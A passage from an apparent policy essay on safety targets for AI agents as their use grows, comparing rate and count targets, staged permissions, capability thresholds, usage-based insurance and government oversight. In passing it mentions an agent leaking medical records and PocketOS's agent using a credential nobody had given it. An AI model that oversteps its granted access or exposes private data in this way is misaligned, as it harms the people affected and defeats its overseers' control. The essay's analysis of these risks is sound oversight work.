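People are affected by the total number of incidents. Weener warned that the public would see a rising number of crashes as worsening safety, even if each flight had become safer. According to GAO, a congressional commission concluded in 1997 that growth in flying would lead to accidents at a frequency "wholly unacceptable to the public". Similarly, an agent that leaks someone's medical records harms that person even if millions of other tasks went well.

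The argument is strongest for harms that cannot be undone. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the first year. If a rate target keeps the risk per opportunity constant while opportunities quadruple every year, the expected number of such disasters is 0.64 in the fourth year alone. A constant limit of 1% a year is much better, but it still allows a 63% chance of disaster over a century. To keep the lifetime risk low, the limit has to fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2%.

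A count target is hard to enforce when incidents are rare. At 0.04 incidents a month, the company has a 62% chance of a year without any. If its true rate were twice as high, it would still have a 38% chance, so a year without incidents is poor evidence that it is meeting the target. Like any target based on recorded incidents, a count target also rewards companies for looking less hard for incidents.

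### Permissions in stages

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting opportunities directly. It might first let an agent read the order database, then make changes that stay reversible for 48 hours, then issue refunds of up to $20, and only later issue larger ones. Each new permission would depend on evidence from the previous stage and from trials of the new action on a copy of the system.

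The rule of three suggests how fast to proceed after n independent trials without a failure:

> permitted opportunities a month = permitted incidents a month × n ÷ 3

With a limit of 0.04 incidents a month, 300,000 trials without a failure would justify 4,000 opportunities a month, and 7.2 million would justify 96,000. One failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and cut the permitted number of opportunities by more than a third.

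Live use without incidents also counts as evidence, but its value depends on how many incidents a month the company can tolerate. If it accepts one, each month without an incident justifies a third more opportunities, and the permitted number can double in under two and a half months. If it accepts 0.04, each such month justifies only 1.3% more, and doubling takes more than four years. Live use is therefore a practical way to justify wider permissions when the company can reverse the agent's mistakes. For rare and irreversible harms, nearly all the evidence has to come from trials.

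These limits are the most practical of the three kinds of target because companies can enforce them without knowing the agent's propensity. However, they also hold back extremely safe agents, which have to wait for the evidence like any other. They cover only the permissions a company knows about, and PocketOS's agent found a credential that nobody had given it. Even if an agent's permissions stay the same, it will have more opportunities for harmful action if it gets more tasks.

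A sensible approach would be to use rate targets for harms that are easy to reverse and count targets for the rest. A company can rarely prove that an agent's propensity for harmful actions is as low as a count target requires, so it would have to meet the target mainly by limiting opportunities.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

Current safety frameworks use a different kind of limit. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for developers to sign under the EU's AI Act. Under the fourth commitment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a developer specifies which systemic risks it would accept before deciding whether to go ahead with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the acceptable level themselves. They must define it in measurable tiers based on a model's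 capabilities, so that they cannot relax it just before a release.

A capability tier doesn't become stricter as use grows, because a model that can write a working cyberattack has the same capability with a thousand users as with a billion. Capability tiers suit harms that one malicious user could cause by succeeding once, but are less suited to deleted databases and mistaken payments, where total harm depends on how often agents have the opportunity to cause it.

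Anthropic's framework began in the same way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version linked capability levels to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced much of this in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. In its first risk report, Anthropic says it assesses catastrophic risk in light of its models' capabilities and its safeguards. Regular reports could take growing use into account, but they do not impose a limit that tightens automatically as use grows.

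The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defined their main thresholds by what a model can do. None of these thresholds works like a count target, which would halve the permitted propensity whenever opportunities doubled.

### Premiums that grow with use

Insurers already think in terms of exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they work with model developers to track how much each customer uses AI. Insurers would also base prices on the agent's safeguards and performance test scores. The paper also proposes a shared database of incidents and an index that compares incidents with usage.

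With such pricing, growth would cost money even if behaviour stayed the same. If each incident costs $50,000, the hypothetical company's expected loss rises from $2,000 to $48,000 a month. An insurer that could see this would raise the premium by roughly $46,000 a month, and the company could then save up to that amount by removing the new opportunities. It could also choose to keep them and pay the higher premium.

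Most insurers cannot yet charge this way. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from agents falls under existing policies that do not mention AI, so nobody has priced it. They also doubt that insurers can rely on past losses, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Test scores would partly replace the missing loss records, but rare failures are hard to measure with tests.

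Insurance works least well for the largest harms. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses for many customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some of these shared losses for now, and suggest that covering catastrophes will require a mutual fund among developers, government support or both.

### Who could hold the total

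A count target for each company does not limit the total. If 1,000 companies each keep to 0.04 expected incidents a month, the expected total is 40 a month. With 3,000 companies it is 120, even though each company still meets its target. To hold the total at 40, each company's target would have to fall as new companies joined.

Aviation never had to divide a total in this way. The fivefold cut was a national goal for the whole industry, and CAST agreed on projects rather than quotas for each airline. That worked in an industry with a few large companies and a regulator with legal powers. The airlines also had a shared interest in preventing crashes, since any crash could frighten passengers away from all of them.

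The large model developers are the nearest equivalent. They handle most agents' tool calls, so they could estimate total use and slow the release of riskier permissions when incidents rise across their customers. But they often can't see what a customer's credentials give an agent access to, and each would lose business if it restricted its agents while competitors did not. Anthropic's policy has a separate part on what the whole industry should do and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

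Insurers could add up exposure across their customers, and Trout and colleagues want the governing body of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, to do so for the whole market. But insurers see only the companies they cover, and they are concerned with the losses they would have to pay for.

Only a government could make unwilling companies share a total. It would need regular reports of agent use, like those it gets from airlines, and the power to investigate serious incidents. Trout and colleagues recommend that the US government require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. A regulator that had those disclosures but no figures on use would have the same problem the FAA had with private planes. The FAA could count accidents, but it couldn't tell how much of any change came from safer flying and how much from people flying less.
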